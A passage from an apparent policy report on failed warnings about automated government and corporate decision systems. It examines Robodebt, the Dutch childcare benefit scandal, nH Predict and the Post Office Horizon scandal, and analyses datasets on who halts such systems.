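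This partial suspension was sensibly placed. When someone didn't respond, nobody had checked whether the averaged income was roughly correct, and the pilot had shown how common this could be. Halting these debts was also reasonably safe, because an unissued debt takes no money from anyone. The government would have had to wait for repayments from people who had been overpaid, but waiting had become less risky because a law passed in late 2016 removed the six-year time limit on recovering such debts.

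A director could get the automatic step turned off without dismantling the rest of the system, so technology was clearly not the obstacle. But Collins could not make the change last, and she seems to have lacked authority that the people above her would recognise. Her silence suggests that she expected them to refuse, although she may also have considered the change part of her job.

By acting without telling her superior, she spared people who hadn't responded an automatic debt for as long as the step was off, which is more than Taylor's emails had achieved. But a halt that senior managers don't know about can't alert them to a problem or set a condition they must meet before restarting. No written order like NIST's stop orders, which set conditions for resuming work, required the Department of Human Services to show that its averaged debts were correct before it turned the automatic step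 back on.

Witnesses told the Royal Commission that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, shouted at staff and lost her temper when they challenged it, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt's reckoning shows a system capable of countering itself*. Golightly died in late 2021 and could not give her side.

### The department pauses the scheme and restarts it

The decision to reverse Collins's change is odd because the department was itself halting parts of the scheme at about the same time. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements after weeks of public criticism. From February to August it also stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The people in charge had approved this measure but not Collins's switch-off,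 which covered much the same group.

The authorised pause didn't fix the error either, because the improvements mainly made the system easier to use. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had a manual step added before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process without giving them better data. The department continued to use averaging, in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years.

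Tudge, the minister in charge of the department, believed he had no power to abandon averaging because Cabinet had approved the scheme. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed this, but pointed out that he could have investigated the problem and taken it to a more senior minister. If he was right, the authority to end the scheme lay at least four levels above Taylor, with Cabinet, which had approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging.

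Whether the scheme was legal should have been the main question in any decision to restart it. On 6 January 2017, the official acting as secretary while Campbell was away asked for legal advice on the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on his request because she was worried that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

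The Ombudsman's office, which was already investigating, asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice. Officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with newer, more favourable advice and the false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. The department's head, Finn Pratt, then assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme met legal requirements. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice and took no steps to check. The Ombudsman's office gave his assurance substantial weight in its April 2017 report, and both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

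By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The Royal Commission found that such deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but that neither department substantively reviewed how the scheme raised debts.

### Warnings from outside the department's hierarchy

Several people who did not answer to Campbell also warned about the scheme or produced evidence that should have caused alarm. Their warnings had more formal weight than a compliance officer's email but did not stop the scheme.

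| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt | The department did not appeal, and its appeals manager took no steps to find out what the ruling meant for other debts |
| February to June 2017 | Consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a report on the scheme's deficiencies | Campbell decided that they should not finish and deliver it, the Royal Commission concluded |
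| July 2017 | Tyson Fawcett, a senior director at the tax office, asked the Department of Human Services for an assurance about its use of tax data | The scheme continued to use tax data until late 2019 |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful | The department's chief lawyer sent Campbell a summary that evening, but neither sought outside advice |
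| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice on averaging | A branch manager did nothing to have it finalised |

Fawcett came closest to telling the department to stop. According to Macdonald, he requested an urgent discussion and asked the department otherwise to "cease and desist" from using the data until the tax office had its assurance. He was concerned about future bulk compliance work and did not rule that the debts were wrong. The scheme could not average incomes without tax office data, so the tax office could have halted it without the agreement of anyone in the benefits system, if it had been willing and legally able to withhold the data. Fawcett's request left the decision with the department, which wanted to carry on.

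The consultants had almost finished their report when work on it ended. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell considered the report's details damaging to the department's reputation and her own. Because the consultants never delivered it, later ministers and officials could not find it among the department's papers and ask what had come of it.

The Clayton Utz advice originated with Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at the Department of Social Services who had worried about averaging since early 2017. Her first request to seek outside advice was refused. After her branch manager, Allyson Essex, developed similar concerns, Lumley was able to instruct the department's lawyers to obtain it. When nothing happened, she compiled a chronology of all the legal advice and raised the matter again in December 2018. The department paid the law firm's bill but left the advice as a draft, and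 the Royal Commission found that Essex had not arranged for it to go to the minister or the secretary. Officials gave conflicting accounts of who had known about it. More than a year later, the government was still raising unlawful debts.

The tribunal's ruling could have been the most useful of these warnings because the tribunal had legal power over the department's decisions. But the ruling directly settled only one debt. The department accepted that loss and carried on with the other cases, treating the ruling much like a reviewer's override of a single decision.

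### What finally ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it within days and looked for ways to keep the court from ruling on income averaging. On 27 March the government's lawyers advised in draft that she had good prospects of success on that point. They recommended that the department get senior legal advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. The department took five months to prepare and deliver the request for that advice. Meanwhile, in June, Deanna Amato brought a second case, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling.

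The Solicitor-General's opinion, delivered on 24 September 2019, concluded that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid. Campbell's successor at the department, Renée Leon, received the opinion that day, but the minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October. The Department of Social Services, now led by Campbell, received it on 7 November. According to Robert's notes, he told Leon on 8 November to stop using averaging. Leon recalled him saying at the same meeting that the government would "double down". The Royal Commission took this to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts without apologising. Robert announced the end of debts based solely on averaging on 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion was delivered.

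The Department of Social Services had already received similar advice in 2014, and Taylor had seen the practical problem in 2016. But officials could not easily leave the Solicitor-General's opinion in draft or answer it with more convenient advice from a junior lawyer. They also faced a lawsuit from Amato. In October another barrister had advised that the government had no properly arguable defence and should make every effort to settle. On 27 November the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, with the government's agreement.

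The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* attributes the end of the scheme to the court's finding. The dates suggest a slightly different explanation, because the government stopped averaging a week before the court's declaration, when it had the Solicitor-General's opinion and expected to lose. The litigation still mattered a great deal, since the draft advice in Masterton's case led the department to consult the Solicitor-General. People with debts and their lawyers therefore stopped the scheme, which staff had not managed to do, by creating a legal problem the department could not settle internally.

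The scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020, and the government cancelled the debts it had based wholly or partly on averaging. Victoria Legal Aid (2020) puts the refunds at A$721 million for 373,000 people, an average of about A$1,900 each. The government also set aside almost 50,000 debts on which nobody had paid anything. The Canberra Times reported that the scheme affected at least 430,000 people, while the Prime Minister said more than 500,000.

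### Consequences for officials and the rules that followed

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. It reversed course and opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, while the departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

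The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Both findings concern officials who deceived someone in a position to object, not the treatment of staff like Taylor. Ignoring a compliance officer's warning is not in itself corruption. A separate inquiry, described in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), applied the public service's code of conduct, which sets wider standards. According to SBS, it found that Campbell had breached the code 12 times and Leon 13 times.

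The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would have helped the people who raised concerns. It said Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services) should genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, and managers should have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. Senior staff should also spend time in frontline roles. Within three months, departments should either finalise draft legal advice or document why they decided not to. Lumley's draft sat untouched for over a year, which would have breached this rule.

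The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, and that departments should publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems. Publishing the rules would have been particularly useful for Robodebt, because an outsider could have found the flaw in averaging with the simple calculation above.

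None of the recommendations gives staff, or the proposed audit body, the power to suspend an automated system. The closest is a rule that staff should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. That would protect a person who complains, but the system could keep sending everyone else debts with the same error. Under the recommendations, a compliance officer in Taylor's position would have a better chance of getting an answer from her managers, but they would still decide whether the system kept running.

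## Do other cases of unheeded warnings show the same pattern?

Two other well-documented scandals, over Dutch childcare benefits and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, broadly follow the same pattern as Robodebt. In both, warnings reached people who could have stopped much of the harm but had reasons to carry on. The nH Predict tool at the American insurer UnitedHealth may be another example, but no court has yet decided whether the main claims about it are true.

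### The Dutch memorandum

Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax service, pays parents childcare benefit in advance and checks their entitlement afterwards. During the 2010s it demanded large sums back from many thousands of parents who had made small mistakes or none.

A scoring model and a recovery rule both did harm. From 2013 the model ranked applications by risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Under the recovery rule, the division reclaimed the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs. Suppose that childcare costs €11,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent pays only €800 of the remaining €1,000. She would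 owe about €180 if the division reduced her benefit in proportion, but under the recovery rule she owed the full €10,000.

The model influenced which parents were checked, and the rule determined the consequences of failing a check. Switching off the model would have spared some parents a check, but it would not have helped those the division selected in other ways.

The best-known internal warning concerned such parents. In 2014 fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the division stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. The division called the case CAF 11, or "Hawaii". The parents received no benefit while the division asked them for information, and most could not use childcare without the benefit.

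Sandra Palmen was the lawyer responsible for making sure the division followed the law. In December 2016 her manager asked her to look into the case and initiate improvements. In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the tax service (Belastingdienst) had not followed the law on stopping benefits. Within days, Palmen wrote her memorandum, which concluded that the service had acted reprehensibly and advised it to change course entirely and compensate the parents through a settlement. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, she objected that the division had left some parents' complaints unanswered for more than two years and had used the wrong legal grounds to stop payments. The tax service later told parliament that she had also asked how the management team could have wanted to appeal despite the risk of losing.

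Several members of that management team discussed the memorandum. They could have settled with the families and stopped litigating without changing any software. The division did not follow the advice, as a committee chair in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, recalled in a debate on the memorandum years later. The division kept fighting individual cases. It also did not raise the memorandum with the tax service's director-general at the time, because it wanted to wait for the National Ombudsman's investigation. The division had stopped the payments nearly three years earlier and a court had just ruled against it, so it had less reason to wait for an independent opinion than it otherwise might have had.

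Officials came across the memorandum again in June 2019. The government's auditors saw it in March 2020 but left it out of their report. They later told PwC, the consultants the government hired to trace what had happened to the memorandum, that it contained nothing new about when senior officials and ministers had learned of the unlawful conduct. That may have been a fair reason given the question they were investigating, but it meant their report did not disclose the advice. Parliament received part of the memorandum on 20 October 2020 and all of it on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), the government's letter presenting the consultants' work.

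Later that month a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax service. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into the wider fight against benefit fraud, reported in 2024 and also found fault with all three branches of the state.

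Because the courts share the blame, Palmen's managers could have stopped only part of the harm. The Council of State had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and gave it up only in October 2019, after journalists and members of parliament had taken up the parents' cause. In 2017 the managers could have ended the Eindhoven case, but they could not have changed how the courts read the law. A government minister later agreed "entirely" that acting on the advice would have prevented a great deal of misery. This is very likely true for the Eindhoven families, but for other parents it depends on whether the division would have gone on to question how it treated them.

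Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025 an internal memo warned that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents from their files. According to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, her ministry said the memo had "never reached" her. Few people can have had a better reason to want such a warning, so its failure to reach her suggests that putting a sympathetic person in charge does not ensure that warnings get through.

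### Forecasts of nursing-home stays

In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that replaces the government's own health coverage, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer saves money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. In 2020, UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay. The naviHealth tool nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need such care.

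Citing internal documents, the health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts. Former employees told STAT that staff who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. No court has tested these findings.

If the report is accurate, the target left very little room for clinical judgment. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A case manager with fifty patients and an average forecast of 20 days would have 1,000 forecast days and a margin of ten days. Two patients who each needed an extra five days would use up that margin. If a third patient also needed more time, she would have to shorten someone else's stay to meet the target.

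Such a target would also hide systematic error. If the tool forecast hospital stays 10% too short for every patient, staff who obeyed the target would send patients home early, and the forecasts would look almost exactly right in the records. In the hospitals described earlier, overrides provided at least some information about faulty alerts, and a penalty for overriding removes that information.

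UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said that the tool "is used as a guide" to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions depend on the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan (Becker's prints the full statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). This contradicts the report of a target less directly than it may seem to, because a tool can have no formal role in a decision while the people who influence the decision are held accountable for every departure from its forecast. Internal documents could help to show whether the staff who worked to the target had such influence.

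Patients' families sued in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a "putative class action", meaning the plaintiffs want to represent all affected members but the court has not yet allowed it. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the members' insurance agreements. The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Even if both figures are correct, they do not give the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. They would show that the company regularly received individual corrections, each of which settled one patient's claim but left the forecasts unchanged.

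The order of 9 March 2026 granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents wholly or partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The documents concern, among other things, how the algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The order does not decide the merits of the case (HMP Global, *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026). UnitedHealth then got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents because some of the records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In May the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name their experts on whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over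 a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

| Point | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| naviHealth used nH Predict to forecast patients' care needs | The company accepts this |
| Managers set a target of staying within 1% of the forecast | Reported by STAT from internal documents, untested in court |
| The tool overrode doctors and decided coverage | Alleged by the plaintiffs, denied by the company |
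| UnitedHealth breached its members' insurance agreements | Alleged, with no ruling yet |

If managers set the target, they could have dropped it in a day and kept the tool for planning. It is less clear what staff told them. Employees have spoken to journalists, and the disclosed documents may show whether they had complained to their superiors first. No lawsuit has ended the practice so far. The company renamed naviHealth in 2024, but this did not change how the forecasts work.

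### Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon in its branches from about September 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, recorded every sale and payment on it. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the system calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, as Fraser (2019) explains in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, his High Court ruling on the software. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the difference. A software fault could therefore leave a subpostmaster owing money even though none was missing.

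Some employees of Fujitsu, whose subsidiary built and ran Horizon, knew before the launch that it could show such illusory losses, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of its final report. The public inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew of the problem or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

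Subpostmasters began to complain almost immediately. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, so they had to telephone. *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a briefing among the inquiry's evidence, notes that they could consult their own transaction records for only 42 days, later 60. The Post Office could obtain more detailed records from Fujitsu, including a clerk's keystrokes. One subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, reported her shortfalls to the helpline many times and kept her own paper records to find the cause. The Post Office called none of the staff who dealt with her as witnesses, so the judge could not establish how many similar cases they knew about (*Post Office Group Litigation*).

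The helplines made it hard to connect such reports. Fujitsu ran one for technical faults and the Post Office ran another for questions about procedure. Shaun Turner told the inquiry that many branches rang the wrong one and that staff sometimes had to transfer them (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *28 February 2023*, 2023). A caller with an unexplained shortfall couldn't know whether she or the software had made the mistake, so either line could have been the right one. Amandeep Singh, who worked on the technical helpdesk as a student, remembered about eight teams of 14 people. If sixty branches had each rung that helpdesk once about the same fault and the calls had been assigned at random, more than half of those roughly 112 people would never have taken one.

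Singh also described a prejudice among his colleagues that callers were incompetent and untrustworthy, although "people were having genuine software problems" (Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*). Computer Weekly also reports from the inquiry that the Post Office constantly told subpostmasters who complained that they were the only ones. This did more damage than failing to collect reports, because a subpostmaster who believes that every other branch balances its books will look for the mistake in her own work or suspect her assistants, and has no reason to seek out others with the same problem.

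### What the Post Office could have stopped

The Post Office could hardly have switched Horizon off once every branch depended on it to serve customers, so the time for a full halt was before or during the roll-out. Anthony Oppenheim, a former finance director of the Fujitsu subsidiary, told the inquiry that the early faults should have been a "showstopper". He said that the roll-out should have waited until they were fixed and that subpostmasters who couldn't balance their books should have been given the benefit of the doubt (Computer Weekly).

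That last remark describes a partial suspension that was available throughout the system's life. The Post Office could have kept Horizon running at the counter but stopped treating its shortfalls as proof of debt or theft. The disputed money would have stayed where it was until somebody investigated. Some shortfalls were surely real, so the Post Office would have lost some money, but it would not have sent innocent people to prison.

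When Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, disputed his shortfall in court, the Post Office pursued him for heavy legal costs that it did not expect to recover. According to an internal document, the purpose was to defend Horizon and deter others "from raising similar allegations" (Computer Weekly's *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Offices head on a spike*). Castleton lost in 2007 and went bankrupt.

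In 2010 the Post Office had evidence of a fault in its Horizon system that affected some sixty branches. This "receipts and payments mismatch" is the first entry in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, the list of faults that Fraser (2019) attached to his judgment. Staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met that autumn to decide how to respond. They warned in their notes that branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known, and that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed the data. They could see that the error was systematic, and they treated that knowledge as a danger to the Post Office.

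The same year, David Smith, then the managing director, commissioned a report to reassure members of parliament who had begun to ask questions. He told the inquiry that he had wanted an honest view, but the report presented only Horizon's strengths (Computer Weekly). The report's writer, Rod Ismay, took information from a senior engineer at Fujitsu, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. Horizon was Fujitsu's own product, so the company was not a neutral source on whether it worked.

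The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the autumn of 2013, after a barrister advised that this same engineer had failed to disclose known faults when he gave evidence. The suspension covered only prosecutions, and the Post Office still relied on Horizon data to hold subpostmasters liable under their contracts.

People outside the company finally connected the reports. Subpostmasters formed an alliance in 2009, after Computer Weekly had published several of their stories, and about 555 of them went to court in 2016 and 2017. The Post Office first denied that Fujitsu's log of known errors existed, then called it irrelevant, and then said the Post Office did not control the log. It handed over 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts were due to exchange their reports. In December 2019 the judge found that the original Horizon "was not remotely robust" and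 that faults had caused shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

By then many hundreds of people had been wrongfully convicted, and many thousands had wrongly borne losses. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) puts compensation at about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000 each. Police are focusing on 15 suspects and have questioned 12 of them (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

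The inquiry's account of who knew what and when is still incomplete. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that he needed some more months and that the remaining five volumes would appear together. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he intends to criticise in the next two volumes, and they may reply before he settles the text. The first volume deals mainly with the victims' suffering and compensation, but it also contains a finding about the version of Horizon now in use. Williams had assumed that this version was much more reliable, but he wrote that recent evidence from Fujitsu and subpostmasters may not wholly justify that assumption.

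### Where the warnings failed

A warning can fail because staff have no way to raise it, the recipient has no power to act, the recipient has a reason not to act, or nobody connects the separate reports. The table shows how these reasons apply to the three cases.

| | Dutch childcare benefit | nH Predict, if the allegations are true | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Management had asked for the review | Appeals by individual patients; the staff's internal route is unclear | Two helplines, and no way to record a dispute in the system |
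| Power | The management team could settle the Eindhoven case, but not change the recovery rule | Managers could drop the target | Helpline staff had none; the Post Office could stop claiming the shortfalls |
| Reason not to act | Compensation, pending cases and earlier court victories | Shorter stays save the insurer money | Confidence in Horizon and the safety of past convictions |
| Joining up | The memorandum did it | Unknown | Fujitsu did some of it, while callers heard that they were alone |

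The lack of a channel for warnings explains the least about these cases. Palmen's own management had asked her to examine the case, which is as good a channel as an employee can hope for. Horizon's helplines were a poor channel, and a better one would probably have helped subpostmasters find each other years before 2009. But their complaints would still have gone to the Post Office, which knew by 2010 that one fault had hit dozens of branches and still defended the system to parliament.

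The table may understate how much the recipient's lack of power matters, because power was often split. A helpline worker could not cancel a debt, and a Dutch manager could not overrule the Council of State. Each could truthfully say that somebody else made the main decision. But in the Dutch and British cases, somebody who knew of the problem could have stopped a substantial part of the harm and chose not to.

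That leaves the recipient's reasons for not acting, which appear in all three columns but are partly inferred. The Post Office's motives are stated openly in the notes of the 2010 meeting and the document on Castleton, whereas the Dutch managers said only that they were waiting for the Ombudsman. Having a motive also does not prove bad faith. People who have defended a system for years can sincerely come to regard every complaint as a user's mistake, much as the drilling crew on the Deepwater Horizon explained away a pressure reading. The warning goes unheeded whether or not the recipient is sincere. In both completed cases, the practice ended only after courts, journalists and members of parliament became involved. Except for the Council of State, which was also slow to change its mind, none of them had to admit a mistake in order to act on the complaints.

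These cases cannot show how often warnings fail, because a successful warning seldom leads to a scandal. Suppose that staff at each of 100 organisations report a serious systematic error, and that one in three failed warnings leads to a public scandal. The public would hear about three scandals if 90 of the warnings succeeded and 30 if only ten did. In both cases, every scandal would include an ignored warning.

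The same problem affects the explanation, because many recipients who do act on a warning probably also face costs and embarrassment. The presence of a motive in three failures therefore does not show how strongly it predicts failure. Investigators also know which complaints turned out to be right, whereas the staff on Horizon's helplines had to distinguish, at the time, calls about software faults from calls by people who had pressed the wrong key. To measure how often warnings work, a researcher would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, such as a complete log of the complaints about a hospital's alerts and what the hospital did about each one.

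## Who has actually stopped automated decision systems?

Most people known to have stopped automated decision systems are regulators, judges, or managers at the organisations that ran them. In the known cases, frontline reviewers almost never ordered the halt. This is partly because others hold that power, and partly because of how researchers find and classify cases, since a stop that staff arrange quietly rarely becomes public.

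### What the incident reports contain

In 972 (80%) of the 1,213 publicly reported incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. He took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms and near harms that a non-profit organisation maintains. The other 241 incidents divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
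| An order from a regulator or another executive body | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The database covers much more than decisions about people. One of the private decisions was Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, and one of the administrative orders grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The court orders are probably more relevant to benefits and similar systems, because 28 of the 41 rested on public law, such as administrative or human-rights law.

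Perez's form had a field for the actor who triggered each stop, but he did not score it separately, so the coding leaves out whoever first called for a halt. If nurses complain about an alert and a committee turns it off, as happened at Michigan, the table would show a private decision and omit the nurses' role. Robodebt counts as a court-ordered stop, although Perez notes that the government had already stopped raising debts by averaging.

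The definition of a stop is also narrow, and it does not seem to be applied consistently. It excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. A shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child is therefore coded as a case without a stop, but Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian is coded as a stop.

Perez's data give little reason to think that human review makes a stop more likely. He found a stop in 23% of the 210 incidents that involved systems assisting a human decision, and in 18% of the 883 that involved other tools that do not act on their own. The difference could plausibly be due to chance, and he warns that the models were least reliable when they classified systems by autonomy.

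Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classes 340 as cases where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, discussed earlier, a stop was possible but absent, mostly for lack of authority (506 cases). The two groups are hard to separate. If a company can switch off its own software but has no duty to do so, one coder may reasonably conclude that a stop was available, and another that it was absent because nobody could require it. The two language models that did the coding disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available.

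Often, the missing authority is the power to compel a system's owner to act, even though the owner is able to. This was the case with the Post Office's claims for shortfalls shown by its Horizon system.

The figure of 506 also depends heavily on Perez's rule that harms from AI-generated content are legal gaps. The rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share of legal gaps among the 632 would fall from 80% to about 41%. At least 210 of the 249 must involve tools that do not act on their own. The high share of missing authority among such tools, mentioned earlier, is therefore weaker evidence about benefits and credit software than it first appears.

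The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable. The two models chose the same type of stop, or no stop, in 80% of incidents. Because most incidents had no stop, chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, based on the chance-corrected score Perez reports. The models agreed in 60% of incidents on whether a stop would have been possible, compared with about 41% by chance. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. But among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout and he did not correct, 83% had no stop, so the result does not depend on the disputed cases.

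The larger problem is that the cases come from a database of reported harm, which contains the failures that became visible. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later. Perez acknowledges that the cases are less likely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm. For example, a journalist would seldom hear about a faulty rule that a clerk quickly persuaded her manager to disable. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often organisations let faulty systems run.

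### Systems that governments cancelled

A study that starts from cancelled systems avoids one of these problems, because it can find cases where no harmful incident occurred. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that public bodies or suppliers had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, and do not claim the list is complete. Police and courts account for 32 of the systems, and benefits for 12.

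In 31 of the 61 cases, governments had already put the system into use. Another 12 systems ended during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Several factors could contribute to one decision. The most common were the government's own doubts about effectiveness (31 cases), criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical media investigations (24) and legal action (19).

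Only ten of the 19 cases counted in the last number were legal challenges. Eight of those succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended when the government stopped the system before a court had reviewed it. In the other nine cases, the legal action was a city council passing a ban.

Redden and colleagues have no category for objections from frontline staff. They wrote 12 detailed case studies and interviewed 23 people. They list government administrators, lawyers, politicians, civil society organisations and activists among the groups they approached, but not staff who worked with the systems every day. These staff could still have influenced many of the decisions to stop systems, because a government that doubts a system's effectiveness has usually heard from somebody that it does not work. Redden and colleagues would count the decision the same way whether that person was an auditor or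 a caseworker.

Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use. Cases where staff brought about the cancellation seem most likely to be among the other 13, since no outside authority appears to have forced those decisions.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how pressure builds on organisations to abandon algorithms, using timelines of 40 campaigns compiled from public documents. The campaigns' targets included chatbots and hiring tools. In 24 campaigns, someone with power over the algorithm had abandoned it in at least one place. The researchers chose cases that were well documented and covered many fields, so this figure does not show how often such campaigns succeed.

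Owners gave up most of the 24 systems by choice, though often under pressure. Oregon's human services department stopped using an algorithm to screen child-welfare calls about two weeks after the Associated Press reported on the risks of similar tools. A senator had contacted the department in the meantime. When an owner refused to stop, courts and executive agencies could force it to, but all such cases took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

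Owners also abandoned consumer products sooner than tools that organisations used on people, often without their knowledge. They found a stand-alone chatbot easier to give up than an algorithm that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to find a replacement quickly, for example by training human assessors.

Staff in this study mainly supplied evidence. Missouri planned to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, using assessments the nurses filled in. The nurses had no power over the algorithm, but they supplied realistic data that outsiders would otherwise have lacked.

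The same study also suggests why some owners would ignore such staff. According to Johnson and colleagues, some owners valued automation because they thought the people who previously made the decisions, such as nurses assessing patients' needs, had "too much empathy" to cut care. An agency that adopts software for that reason is likely to see a nurse's objection as further proof that it needed the software.

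A decision to abandon an algorithm often leaves much of its effect in place. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where the algorithm had been in use, owners did not reconsider past decisions. A supplier can also keep selling a product that one customer has dropped. After Los Angeles stopped using the predictive policing program PredPol, the company changed its name and stayed in business. A reviewer who gets her own office to stop using a faulty product does not protect people whose cases other offices decide with it.

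### A department pauses its cancellations

The head of an Australian government department halted automated benefit cancellations in July 2024, although the law had changed more than two years earlier. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs to receive benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework with Services Australia, which operated Robodebt before the agency was renamed.

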